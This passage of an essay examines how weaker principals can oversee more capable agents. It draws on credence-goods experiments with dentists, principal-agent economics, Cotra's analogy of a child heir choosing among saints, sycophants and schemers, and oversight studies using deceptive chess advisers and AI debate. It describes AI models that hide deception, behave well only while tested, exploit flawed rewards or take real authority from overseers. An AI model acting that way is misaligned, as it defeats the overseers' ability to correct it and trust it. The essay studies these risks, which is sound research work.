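The failure of verifiability is more surprising, because economic theory predicted that it would work as well as liability. A seller who has to bill honestly can set prices 4 points apart, such as 6 and 10, so that she earns 4 points from either treatment and has no reason to choose the wrong one. But sellers set prices like these only about 4 per cent of the time. At the usual prices of 6 and 8, a seller who billed honestly still earned 4 points from the cheap treatment and only 2 from the expensive one. Her customers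 could see which treatment she gave them but didn't know which one they needed, and monitoring alone protected them very little. Monitoring helped more when combined with reputation and competition, but even then, sellers undertreated 36 per cent of those who needed the expensive treatment.

With no safeguards, 13 of the 48 sellers provided the cheap treatment and charged for the expensive one in every round, but about as many always provided the right treatment. The high rate of overcharging suggests that some of this second group still overcharged. Some customers were therefore protected by their seller's character, but nobody could tell in advance which sellers would treat them properly.

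The liability result shows how valuable perfect enforcement would be, but not that anyone could achieve it. In the experiment, the rules of the game prevented undertreatment, and the computer had a record of what every customer needed. A real court has to find out what a patient needed, and it usually does so only after the patient has suspected something and complained.

The evidence on competition is also mixed. *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets* (Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, 2013) found more fraud in a laboratory experiment when sellers competed on price than when prices were fixed. But *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market* (Rasch and Waibel, 2015) found that German garages had less incentive to defraud customers when competition was more intense. In Zurich, the number of dentists nearby made no significant difference. *Credence goods markets, online information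 and repair prices* (2023) found that online ratings help customers find sellers who provide suitable quality at reasonable prices, especially on platforms that filter out untrustworthy reviews.

### Who judges the surgeon

Patients have other protections besides shopping around, the most familiar of which is licensing. Doctors have to satisfy other doctors that they are competent before they can practise, which excludes many frauds whom patients could not identify. But a licence is better evidence that a doctor is competent than that she will act in her patients' interests. The Zurich dentists were qualified, and more than a quarter of them still recommended needless fillings.

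In a study in India by Das and colleagues, which Gottschalk and colleagues summarise, private providers without medical qualifications diagnosed and treated test patients about as well as public providers did, because they made more effort. About 70 per cent of all the providers gave some unnecessary treatment.

A second opinion checks the advice in a particular case, and the Zurich figures give a rough idea of its value. If the test patient had picked two of the 180 dentists at random, both would have recommended a filling about 8 per cent of the time. They would have disagreed about 40 per cent of the time, which even a patient who knows nothing about teeth can notice. If he had then asked a third dentist and followed the majority, he would have been wrongly advised about 19 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent with a single dentist. Agreeing to a filling only if two dentists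 recommended it would have protected him better, but the same rule might lead another patient to refuse a filling he needed. The calculation also assumes that the dentists don't know one another's advice, so it would be too optimistic if the first dentist recommended a friend.

The mere prospect of a second opinion may have little effect on what experts recommend. In half of the Zurich visits, the patient said he had uploaded his X-ray to a website where dentists give free advice and was waiting for an answer. This made no significant difference to the recommendations, possibly because the online dentists could offer a diagnosis but weren't competing to treat him. Laboratory results in *Second Opinions in Markets for Expert Services* (Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, 2016) were more encouraging, and Gottschalk and colleagues describe second opinions in that setting as a potentially effective way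 to reduce overtreatment.

Patients who seem knowledgeable can get better treatment. Gottschalk and colleagues also describe experiments by Currie and colleagues, who sent students with the same flu-like complaint to doctors in Chinese hospitals. Doctors prescribed antibiotics to 39 per cent of students who signalled that they knew about inappropriate antibiotic use, compared with 64 per cent of those who did not. Anyone can learn facts about flu in advance because they apply to every patient who has it. But whether a shadow on an X-ray needs a filling depends on the particular tooth, so the patient has to ask another dentist.

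Some patients have a doctor in the family. Balafoutas and colleagues cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Better access to advice may not explain the whole difference, because doctors' families may also differ from other people in their health or their attitude to surgery.

Malpractice courts add the threat of a penalty, which is the loss that makes misconduct unprofitable in the deterrence condition set out earlier. Judges are rarely doctors, so courts generally rely on medical witnesses to explain what a competent colleague would have done. Courts also depend on somebody noticing the problem first, because a patient who never learns that her operation was unnecessary will not sue.

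Professional review can catch misconduct that no patient has noticed, because colleagues can compare the records with a common standard, such as the Swiss dental association's binding guidelines. But a standard protects patients only if somebody enforces it. Swiss practices must also display their price level, which anyone can check, yet 60 per cent of the practices in the Zurich study didn't. The practices that displayed it recommended significantly fewer unnecessary fillings, perhaps because dentists who follow one rule tend to follow others. The experiments don't measure how willing colleagues are to find fault with one another.

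Customers can sometimes protect themselves without an expert's help. Balafoutas suggests asking a mechanic to leave the old parts in the boot and checking a taxi's route on a phone. But most of a patient's protection comes from people who know roughly as much as her doctor and can check the doctor's work.

The third step of the reply was therefore wrong to require that the person who trusts be about as capable as the person trusted. A client can trust a far more capable expert as long as somebody able to judge the expert does so on the client's behalf, and somebody can act on the verdict. A surgeon may be far more capable than her patient, but some other surgeons are close enough to her in skill to judge her work.

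This supports trust in everyday experts, but does little to support trust in a system more capable than every human expert. Gottschalk and colleagues could count the needless fillings only because four other dentists could recognise them. If those dentists had been no better able to judge than the patient, the study would have collected 180 recommendations with no way to tell which were wrong.

### When nobody can answer for the result

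Experts often have to trust other experts, as patients do. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in papers from 1985 and 1991 that scientists depend on colleagues whose work they cannot fully check. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) explains that, on Hardwig's argument, no single member of a large team has the full justification for its result. Either only the team as a whole knows the result, or each member knows it but relies on trust in the others in place of some of the evidence. Hardwig called the members' trustworthiness "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge".

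Having one expert check another does not remove the need for good character, because every chain of checks eventually relies on someone whom nobody is checking. A patient who consults a second surgeon has to trust that surgeon to be honest, and an editor has to trust a reviewer to read the paper carefully. Scientists reduce the risk by recording their work so that another expert can examine it later, but they still have to trust one another to keep truthful records.

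Inkeri Koskinen argues that AI breaks these chains. She distinguishes trust from reliance: people can rely on a bridge, but they can trust only those who could betray them and can take responsibility for their own actions. When scientists use an instrument they don't understand, they trust the people who built it and do understand it. Many AI systems have no such people, because the calculations are too fast and complex for any human to follow, including the developers. Nobody can therefore take full, informed responsibility for the results.

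Juan Durán and Nico Formanek had already defended a more permissive view in 2018, arguing that scientists may rely on a simulation they cannot follow if it consistently gives reliable results. Scientists can establish its reliability by validating its outputs, testing how robust they are, examining its past successes and failures, and drawing on expert knowledge. Koskinen accepts that this describes current practice well but objects that it ignores who is responsible.

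Another possible reply is that human minds are opaque too. John Zerilli and colleagues similarly argue that people demand more transparency from automated decision systems than human decision-makers can provide. Koskinen answers that science has never depended on access to scientists' minds, because scientists have to justify a claim publicly, however they came to believe it, so that others can examine the justification. An opaque system's result may have no such independent justification. She agrees with Eamon Duede that opacity does no harm when a system only suggests a hypothesis and scientists justify it by other means.

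Koskinen makes a good case that something is missing, but the lack matters less in some cases than in others. A patient may care more about how often a scanner misses a tumour than about who can explain its calculations. A company can accept legal liability for a product that nobody fully understands, and the laboratory customers did well under liability without understanding their treatments any better. Opacity is also different from a capability gap. In one of Koskinen's examples, a small printed patch makes image classifiers report a toaster whatever else is in the picture. Even a child could see that this answer is wrong, although nobody entirely understands why the patch works.

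Durán and Formanek's approach relies on this ability to recognise mistakes. Koskinen points out that scientists will probably notice if a classifier labels a seagull as a toaster, but they may miss an equally serious error that is harder to see. The testers need an independent way to check whether the system's answer is right, even if they don't need to understand how the system reached it.

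## The child heir who must hire an adult: what economics says about agents smarter than their principals

Clients of doctors and mechanics rely largely on other experts to judge the work. Writing about AI, Ajeya Cotra and the economist Robin Hanson have each imagined a client who may not have that help, a rich child who must choose an adult to manage their affairs. Cotra uses the example to show how much danger the child is in. Hanson uses a nearly identical one to argue that more capable adults might well leave the child better off.

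Economists call the person who delegates a task the principal and the person who carries it out the agent. The dispute is partly about children and partly about how much we can learn about AI from economists' models of principals and agents.

### Saints, sycophants and schemers

In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, Cotra asks readers to imagine that they are eight years old and have inherited a trillion-dollar company, with no trusted adult to help them. The child must hire someone to run the company, invest her money and make the decisions a parent would make, such as where she goes to school. She can give applicants interviews and work trials, but she can't read their CVs or call their former employers. Many people apply because she is so rich.

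Some applicants are saints, who want to look after her long-term interests. Others are sycophants, who want to please her now or follow the letter of her instructions, whatever happens later. Still others are schemers, who have their own plans and want her wealth and power to carry them out.

Cotra considers three ways of choosing. The child could ask the applicants to explain their strategies, but she can't tell a good strategy from one that only sounds good. She could show them how she would make the decisions and hire the adult whose decisions are most like hers. But an adult who ran the company like an eight-year-old would ruin it, and a schemer could imitate her until he had the job. Or she could give several adults temporary control and see who makes her happiest and richest. Even if nobody can seize the company during the trial, a sycophant will aim for those results, and a schemer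 will produce them while he waits.

The tests fail because they measure only behaviour, and all three kinds of applicant have reason to behave well while the child is choosing. In Cotra's analogy, the child stands for an AI model's developers and the hiring process stands for training, which repeatedly adjusts the model until it scores well. Several different motives could earn the same score. She illustrates this with imaginary objects called thneebs. If every thneeb in the training examples is red and has a certain shape, a model that has learned the colour scores as well as one that has learned the shape, and the developers can't tell from the scores which model they have.

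Developers who later find that a model won approval by deceiving them can penalise the deception. But the penalty might teach the model either to be honest or to hide its deception better, and Cotra doubts developers could tell which it had learned if it were good enough at hiding deception.

Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, study agents that can't tell a test from the real task. According to a summary by two other economists, Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang, a principal who can run enough tests on an agent with imperfect memory can do as well as if she had known from the start whom to trust. Misaligned agents either eventually reveal themselves or behave well to avoid being caught. This would give the principal an advantage over employers who hire people, since applicants know when they are being interviewed. But the heir would still have to recognise a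 bad decision, and the advantage disappears if the agent learns to recognise tests.

Cotra returned to the heir in a 2023 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, where she also discussed having one AI make plans and another carry out only the plans that make sense to people. This would give the child a veto, but the child might approve a ruinous plan that sounded sensible. If she rejected every plan she couldn't follow, she would lose much of the benefit of hiring an adult.

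Cotra offers the story as an aid to intuition, and it leaves out how common each kind of applicant is. If nearly all were saints, the child could probably choose at random and be fine. Optimists about AI think training may find the equivalent of saints quite easily, or that models won't have long-term goals at all. Cotra gives significant weight to the pessimistic view but calls her opinion fairly unstable.

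### Hanson's case for abler agents

*Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (Hanson, 2019) responds to a scenario by Paul Christiano in which AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as profits or a low number of complaints to the police, and some of them seek influence until people lose control. Hanson took this to mean that more capable agents would gain so much at their principals' expense that the principals would end up worse off. He replied that economists have studied agency problems for decades and that he knew of nothing in their work to support this.

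A principal always has to pay an agent enough to take the job. An agency rent is what the agent gains beyond that, because neither the principal nor rival agents can see everything it knows and does. In an invented example, a project earns its owner 100 if it succeeds, and a manager's hard work raises the chance of success from 40 to 80 per cent. Working hard costs him the equivalent of 10. If the owner could watch him, she would pay him 10 for his effort. But she sees only whether the project succeeds, so she has to offer a bonus B for success that makes hard work worth his while:

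0.8B − 10 ≥ 0.4B, so B ≥ 25.

With a bonus of 25, the manager receives 20 on average for effort that costs him 10, so his rent is 10. The owner keeps 60 on average. She would keep 70 if she could watch him, and 40 if she offered no bonus and he was lazy.

A principal can also lose out when the agent earns no rent. If a lazy manager's project succeeded 60 per cent of the time, the bonus needed to induce effort would be 50, and the owner would do better to offer none. She would then forgo effort that would create 20 of value at a cost of 10. Hanson calls it agency failure when a difficult relationship gives the principal less of what she wants.

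The research Hanson describes has found many things that make agency problems worse, but greater intelligence in the agent is not one of them. The problems grow when agents can hide information and actions from the principal and from other agents, when luck and poor information obscure how hard the agent worked, when agents are hard to replace or can easily coordinate, when either side is impatient or afraid of risk, and when principals can threaten more extreme outcomes. The models usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, and Hanson says the rents in them are typically still modest. He thinks it plausible that losses grow in proportion to the amount of activity. In that case, AI agents that doubled what people gain from delegation would also double what they lose by it, and people would still be better off.

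He then imagines a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs agents to manage a kingdom. He finds it far from obvious that the child does worse on average when the agent is more capable, or when all the candidates become more capable, and he suspects the opposite. So he puts the burden of argument on anyone who thinks AI is radically different from the cases economists have studied. When he wrote, Google Scholar listed 234,000 papers with the keyword "principal-agent". He adds that even if AI agency problems turn out to be unusually severe, it is too early to work on them before knowing the details. He wrote this in 2019, and it is harder to defend now that firms give real work to AI agents.

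### Actions the owner has never thought of

Carlier and Davidson examined this argument in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). Their most important objection is that in nearly all the models, the principal knows every action open to the agent, though she may not see which one he takes. A perfectly rational agent in such a model is very good at choosing among these actions, but he can't surprise her with one she didn't know about.

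Suppose the manager in the example discovers a way to fake a success in the accounts that costs him 2. He now collects the bonus of 25 every time, which leaves him with 23, compared with 10 for honest work. The project really succeeds only 40 per cent of the time, so the owner keeps 15 on average, compared with 40 if she had offered no bonus. The manager was already perfectly rational, but he has now thought of something she hasn't, and her incentive scheme rewards him for doing it.

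The economist Daniel Garrett gave Carlier and Davidson a more extreme example. A principal rewards an agent for reducing carbon dioxide and believes that carbon capture is the only way to do it. She doesn't think of another chemical reaction that would also work but would indirectly kill everyone, so she could end up rewarding the agent for using it. Garrett suggested that economists pay little attention to these cases because the conclusion follows so immediately from the assumptions. He warned against reading the research as proof that such cases cannot happen.

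This objection removes much of the support Hanson draws from perfectly rational agents. A superhuman system would be dangerous largely because of the options it could find, and the usual models fix the options in advance. Carlier and Davidson also searched for models with a principal less rational than the agent. Despite what they call extensive searching and conversations with several contract theorists, they found only two papers. Takuro Yamashita, another economist they consulted, explained that most questions economists ask require limiting the agent's rationality instead, as with a consumer who makes mistakes when dealing with a large firm. A reader of the essay pointed out that they don't describe their search in enough detail for anyone to repeat it.

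Carlier and Davidson also call the models brittle, because small changes to the assumptions can change the results completely. In the example, the bonus doubled when a lazy manager's chance of success rose from 40 to 60 per cent. This brittleness makes it hard to say how large AI agents' rents would be in general. Carlier and Davidson expect rents to rise if tasks become more complex or harder to monitor, but to fall if developers can cheaply copy AI agents and make them compete.

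Even if rents stayed modest, Christiano's scenario might still be possible. He told Carlier and Davidson that he expects AI systems to earn ordinary rents and people to become richer in absolute terms, much as the rise of China makes Americans richer. The danger would come later, if the systems had accumulated enough wealth and influence to win a conflict. Economists wouldn't count the resulting harm as an agency rent, just as they wouldn't if an employee saved his wages, bought a gun and shot his employer.

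### Who punishes a regent?

In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, Armstrong (2019) compares Hanson's monarch with real ones. Edward V of England's protector deposed him, became Richard III and probably had him killed. The Empress Dowager Cixi put the Guangxu Emperor of China under house arrest. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in present-day Thailand, lost his throne to his chief administrator after 36 days. Armstrong argues that economists mostly study places where strong institutions punish gross misconduct. Hanson's conclusion therefore depends on institutions or rivals being able to restrain powerful AI agents, and Armstrong doesn't think anyone can count on that.

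A commenter objected that Armstrong had selected his examples, and that he should have compared how often advisers depose child rulers and adult ones. Equal rates would be some evidence that a gap in wisdom doesn't make delegation more dangerous. Nobody in the discussion produced any figures, and they might be hard to interpret anyway, because a child king usually has fewer loyal soldiers than an adult king as well as less experience. Richard didn't have to outwit Edward, who was twelve and in his custody. Rivals did eventually punish Richard, who died in battle two years later, but that was too late to help Edward.

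The argument about enforcement also shows where Hanson's claim about averages could fail. In another invented example, nine regents in ten are honest. An honest regent of ordinary ability benefits the kingdom by 10 and a dishonest one harms it by 20, for an average gain of 7. More capable regents benefit the kingdom by 15 if they are honest but harm it by 200 if they are not, for an average loss of 6.5. If courts and rival nobles could still limit a dishonest regent's damage to 20, the more capable regents would produce an average gain of 11.5. The share of honest regents is the same in all three cases, so whether the child should want a more capable regent depends on whether anyone can still limit the damage.

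Carlier and Davidson agree with Armstrong that most agency models take enforcement for granted, but they don't think this is the main weakness in Hanson's argument. They find enforcement plausible while AI systems are about as smart as people, or if powerful AI systems enforce the contracts. They also argue that people who couldn't enforce contracts with AI systems would promptly notice and stop using them. This last argument is weak because, as a commenter replied, a deceptive system might give no sign of trouble until it was too late. People might also know that they couldn't enforce the contracts and carry on anyway, because the losses so far were small compared with the benefits.

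It also isn't clear what a contract with an AI system would be. Another commenter thought that developers would delegate tasks by shaping a system's motives, which leaves a court with nothing to enforce. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that incentive pay, the standard remedy for managers whose interests differ from their shareholders', "has no purchase" on an artificial agent. Carlier and Davidson suggest that computing power could replace wages, though this would work only if the system wanted computing power.

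### Hanson's answers

Hanson replied in the comments on Carlier and Davidson's essay that he had never claimed the research was strong evidence against high rents, only that the burden of argument lay with the other side. He also dismissed the complaints about brittle and limited models because critics could make them about any theory in any field.

Hanson's best answer was that real principals are often unaware of things their agents can do. If models that ignore this unawareness failed to explain a large share of real agency problems, economists would have had every reason to write better ones. He concluded that anyone worried about AI must either claim that unawareness would be very different in kind or scale with AI, or write the missing models and show that they are useful. Carlier and Davidson accepted that the most extreme scenarios involve unawareness on a very different scale. They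 granted that this counts against those scenarios, but thought such unawareness would follow fairly naturally from a sudden and massive gap in intelligence.

Hanson is right that ignorant owners are common and that most of their businesses survive. A likely reason is that somebody else usually knows what the owner doesn't. She may never have heard of a particular accounting trick, but her auditor has, and so have other managers who would like the job. This fits Hanson's own point that agency problems are worse when the agent can hide things from other agents as well as from the principal. People can seldom hide a whole category of misconduct from everyone in their profession. A superhuman system might find an action that no auditor or rival manager had thought of. So if rents stay modest because agents have peers, evidence from human economies can't show that rents would stay modest for an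 agent without peers.

### Newer models with a weaker principal

Economists have started to write some of the models Hanson asked for. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) lists three other models in which an agent or seller may know of possibilities that the principal has not considered. So Carlier and Davidson's count of two is probably too low now, although being unaware of a possibility is not quite the same as being less rational.

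In Francetich and Schipper's model, a customer hires a contractor without realising how much his costs might vary. If she hasn't considered that the job might be expensive, every high-cost contractor has a reason to tell her, because otherwise she won't offer enough for him to take it. If she hasn't considered that it might be cheap, no contractor tells her, so she can't rely on the agent to correct her ignorance when he profits from it.

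Deng and Li (2026) go further in *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* and let the agent choose which of its abilities the principal sees. Suppose a job is worth 100 to the principal and costs the agent 30. If she can't verify its costs, the agent can behave as though the job cost 100. She then pays 100 and gains nothing, while the agent keeps the surplus of 70. Even if she can verify them, the agent can still secure at least 1/e (about 37 per cent) of the largest possible surplus, and her share can be tiny. The agent could do this without being any smarter than she is, as long as she never suspects it of hiding something.

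Deng and Li's result is a clear counterexample to the idea that perfectly rational agents earn only modest rents. It lends less support to fears of catastrophe, because the principal can verify the pattern of results and never does worse than if she had hired nobody. The model also has only one agent, whereas a real customer might learn the true cost by asking a competitor.

A principal can also limit the damage without knowing what the agent wants. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) imagine an AI that knows exactly who needs a risky treatment and wants either to help or to harm the doctor it advises. The doctor knows that 40 patients in 100 need treatment, and gives the AI a characteristic that divides them into groups of 60 and 40. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, and the AI reports this. A hostile AI could instead report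 that two thirds of the larger group need it and nobody in the smaller group does. Two thirds of 60 is 40, so the report matches the doctor's records, and the doctor treats 60 people who don't need it.

Fudenberg and Liang's solution is to limit how many patients the AI can influence. If a quarter of all patients need treatment and the doctor tells the AI only about a characteristic that picks out one patient in 100, a hostile AI can cause at most one wrong treatment per 100 patients. The same limit means a friendly AI can help at most one patient in 100. The protection also depends on the AI only giving advice. An heir could do something similar by letting an adult she didn't trust manage one shop out of a hundred, provided he had no way to take over the rest.

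Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, drops the assumption that owners can enforce how their agents use resources. His AI agents care partly about the firm's profits and partly about a score that is worthless to the owner, such as one earned by passing a test without solving the problem behind it. As agents divert more computing power to raising the score, firms have less use for workers and wages fall. The remaining useful work becomes more profitable at the margin, which discourages further diversion. But Pinter also assumes that diversion makes a disaster affecting all firms more likely. The disaster would reduce profits but not the score, so a higher risk makes useful work less attractive to the agents. Depending on which effect is stronger, the economy can settle at a low or a high level of diversion.

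Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central answers implied little diversion for now. That is weak evidence. Wages restrain the agents in his model only because the agents already care about profits, and the owners also know what their agents want. Other new work still gives the principal the advantage. In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026), for example, the principal knows how the world works and the agent is mistaken about it.

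### What each child still has

Cotra takes away almost everything that protects a real heir. Her child has no relatives to ask and no references to read, and hands over all practical control of the company. Cotra doesn't mention courts, but an eight-year-old who couldn't tell that anything was wrong would have no reason to go to one. The other applicants are able adults, but the child only compares them and never asks them to criticise one another. The only protection Hanson removes is the monarch's adulthood, so his child may still have relatives, judges and ambitious nobles who would be glad to expose a corrupt minister. Relatives don't always protect an heir, though, since Richard III took the throne from his nephew Edward V.

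Both children will also grow up. Cotra's heir eventually understands her mistake, probably when she is already penniless, but a luckier child might find out in time. The people overseeing a superhuman system could not expect to become as capable as it is.

A monarch can also lose control while still signing every order. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies economists' distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. An AI system that selects the options and describes the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers still give final approval. It doesn't need superhuman ability to do this if managers rarely look beyond the options it gives them.

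The table shows which of the usual assumptions seem to hold for near-human systems and which would hold for superhuman ones. Near-human systems match or exceed skilled people at some work and fall short at the rest.

| Usual assumption | Near-human system | Superhuman system |
|---|---|---|
| The principal knows what the agent could do | Already fails in some cases | Fails |
| The principal knows what the agent wants | Already fails | Fails unless research on motives succeeds |
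| Other people can recognise misconduct | Holds where experts can follow the work in time | Fails for the most advanced work |
| The agent cares about rewards and penalties | Unproven | Unproven |
| Somebody can enforce the agreement | Mostly holds | Fails if the system can resist or persuade its overseers |

An agent doesn't have to be smarter than its overseers to break either assumption. Near-human systems most clearly break the second. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) observes that classic models assume the principal knows the agent's bias, and calls this unrealistic for AI. The first assumption is failing too. Pinter cites the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a case of AI agents harming other firms. OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack.

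Some evidence also goes against Hanson's claim that smarter agents are no more of a problem. *Governing AI Agents* quotes a 2022 machine-learning paper which found that more capable agents often exploit flaws in the reward their designers specify, scoring higher than less capable agents on that reward and lower on what the designers wanted. The rewards were flawed to begin with, so this doesn't show that ability is harmful when the principal has asked for the right thing. But the eight-year-old is unlikely to ask for the right thing, and she would be safer with an adult who wasn't clever enough to take full advantage of her mistakes.

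## Weak chess players and lay judges advised by stronger parties who may lie

If Cotra's heir had asked the applicants to criticise one another, the honest ones might have told her what she couldn't work out for herself. Researchers have tried versions of this with weak chess players whose stronger advisers may be lying, and with judges who hear two AI systems argue for opposite answers. The experimenters can check the right answer, so they can see how often the weaker party was fooled.

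### Deception Chess

*Deception Chess* describes a game that volunteers from the online forum LessWrong played in 2023 as a small-scale version of people taking advice from AI systems that may be deceiving them. The player, Alex, had a US Chess Federation rating of about 800 to 900, where higher numbers mean stronger players. His three advisers had ratings of up to about 1500 to 1600. Zane, who organised the game, advised him honestly, while the other two tried to make him lose. Alex knew that he was being deceived but not by whom.

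Alex's opponent was a chess program whose rating Zane estimated at 1200 to 1300. Ideally it would have beaten Alex every time and lost to his advisers every time, but Alex and his advisers were too close in strength for any program to do both. The four of them discussed the moves in an online chat for two and a half hours, and Alex won.

He did it by judging the moves instead of the people. For each suggestion he asked whether it would leave him in a better position than the alternatives, which he found much easier than thinking of the best move himself. He took it as a strong sign when all three advisers agreed, and he avoided positions that looked risky even when the advisers strongly recommended them. He was much worse at judging the people. At the end he thought there was a 70 per cent chance that Aphyer, one of the liars, was the honest adviser.

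Aphyer had earned this trust by giving almost entirely good advice, planning to betray Alex later. The program then played so badly that he never got the chance, though he thought another 15 moves would probably have been enough. At one point Zane, the honest adviser, recommended a queen move that Aphyer also thought was best. To steer Alex away from it, Aphyer made up a worry that the queen might get trapped. A chess engine later showed that the worry was correct and that Zane's move could have lost the game, so Aphyer's lie had helped Alex by accident.

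Zane called the result hopeful but doubted it would hold for a larger gap. He suspected the effect might vanish between a beginner and Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. He also expected a deceptive AI would have many more opportunities than the liars had, and might need only one. Alex agreed that his method probably wouldn't work across a much larger gap.

The second game had a wider skill gap and went worse. Max Thibodeaux was new to chess, and his three advisers were all rated about 1900 on Chess.com. Again, two of them were lying. On move 22, one of the liars told him to capture a rook. The honest adviser insisted that this was a terrible blunder, but the group was running out of time and Max took the rook immediately. His opponent then took his queen, which effectively decided the game.

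Afterwards Max said he was sure this adviser had been lying. He hadn't realised there were two liars, but when he learned this he picked out the other one with 90 per cent confidence. Max had lost even though he identified both of his liars, while Alex had won despite trusting one. Max may have become sure only because of the blunder, when it was too late to help.

The wider gap also made it harder for the honest adviser to show he was right. The advisers could rarely discuss more than a move or two ahead with a beginner, so they fell back on general principles, and a liar can usually find one that supports a bad move. Max also misread the chess notation and played at least one move that nobody had suggested. Forum readers disagreed about whether this spoiled the experiment. One argued that a beginner who kept misreading the notation would lose even if all his advisers were honest. Another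 replied that people who oversee AI will also be confused and short of time, so a realistic test should include both. That is a fair point, but it means nobody can tell how much of the defeat was due to the lies.

Zane later wrote that he never organised more than two games. They are useful mainly as illustrations, and stronger evidence requires experiments with many more judgements.

### How a debate before a judge works

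In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two equally strong systems argue against each other for different positions, and a weaker judge, a person or another AI model, decides which answer is right. The proposal relies on the idea that it is harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one.

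In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. Each question had one right and one wrong answer, and the researchers assigned each debater one to defend. In each of three rounds, both debaters wrote up to 150 words without seeing what the other was writing, but they could read and attack each other's arguments in the next round. They could also quote the story, and software marked quotations that matched the text as verified. The judge read the whole exchange and chose an answer.

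For comparison, Khan and colleagues gave some judges only the question and the two possible answers. Others questioned a single AI adviser, which defended the right answer half of the time and the wrong answer the other half. The table shows how often the judges were right. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Judges | No help | One adviser | Debate | Reading the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% (estimate) |
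| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

People who read a debate did almost as well as people who could read the story. Debate readers were also more likely to be right when they were more confident. When Khan and colleagues kept only the judgements made with at least 75 per cent confidence, about two thirds of the questions remained and 94 per cent of the answers were right.

The researchers then made the AI systems more persuasive, for example by having them write several drafts and submit the one that another model found most convincing. AI judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. The judges became less accurate when they heard from a single, more persuasive adviser. Persuasive skill seems to help a judge when an equally skilled debater argues the other side.

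When people chose the wrong answer after a debate, the most common reason was that the debater with the right answer had argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations. An honest adviser also has to be good at explaining, as Zane and Max's adviser both found.

Khan and colleagues acknowledge limits to these results. The debaters were stronger than the judge only because they had read the story, which the judge could have understood too. The verified quotations also mattered a great deal, because without them a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story and the judge couldn't find out.

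### Debates about things the judge can already see

A superhuman system would know things its overseers don't, and it would also reason better than they do about facts that everyone can see. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this gap in reasoning in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They used nine sets of questions, including some on mathematics, logic and science where the judge had the same information as the debaters. The judges were all AI models, mostly weaker than the debaters.

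Debate again worked better than a single adviser. But when the judge had all the information, debate was hardly better than letting the judge answer without help. One of the two middling judges improved slightly with debate, and the other showed no clear change. The weakest judge and a judge as strong as the debaters both did better on their own.

Kenton and colleagues also tested a stronger system that argued for the answer it would have given itself. A single adviser convinced the judge about equally often whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against the adviser, the judge rejected its wrong answers much more often, but accepted its right answers slightly less often. Developers might use the judge's verdicts to train the stronger system, and a judge who accepts whatever a single adviser argues for would then reward its mistakes along with its correct answers.

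Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, got better results with newer models and a slightly different method. One copy of a strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a second copy decided whether to agree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. In one pairing, the strong model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which solved about 60 per cent of the puzzles on its own, and the judge was Opus 4.5, which solved 29 per cent.

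In three of the five pairings, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that weights recognising right and wrong solutions equally. The judge mainly became less likely to accept wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference.

Elasky and colleagues think a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checks what the critic says. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic, treating the critic's disagreement as one more opinion to summarise. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but this one makes sense. A critic is worth hearing because it is more able than the judge, and the judge must still be able to test the critic's claims. A judge can test a claim about a program by running the program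 on an input where the critic expects it to fail, whereas Max could not test claims about a chess position.

Letting the two sides reply to each other made no measurable difference, so the judge got nearly all the benefit from the critic's first statement. Kenton and colleagues also found that three rounds of debate were no better than one. Debate seems to help because a capable critic looks for the mistake, and a long argument afterwards adds little, at least on tasks like these.

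### Human judges and frontier models

None of the judges in those two studies were people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people online to judge debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The debates were about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life or the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. For example, someone who thought supersonic airliners had never existed would probably also get more detailed questions about them wrong.

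The share of judges who chose the right answer to the detailed question rose from 41.3 per cent before reading a debate to 57.6 per cent afterwards. Among judges who questioned a single adviser, the share went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which is no real change.

The improvement is statistically significant, but it is smaller than it looks. Guessing would have been right half the time, and the percentages imply that only about 92 people judged these debates. With so few judges, 57.6 per cent isn't clearly better than guessing or than the 48.8 per cent in the other group. The debate group also started ten points lower, which left it more room to improve.

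It is also far below the 88 per cent in Khan and colleagues' experiment. The debaters there could quote from a text, whereas Carro and colleagues' debaters could support their claims only with more claims, which is close to the situation Khan and colleagues warned about. The experiments also differ in other ways, including the false beliefs that many judges started with, so the lack of verified evidence may explain only part of the difference.

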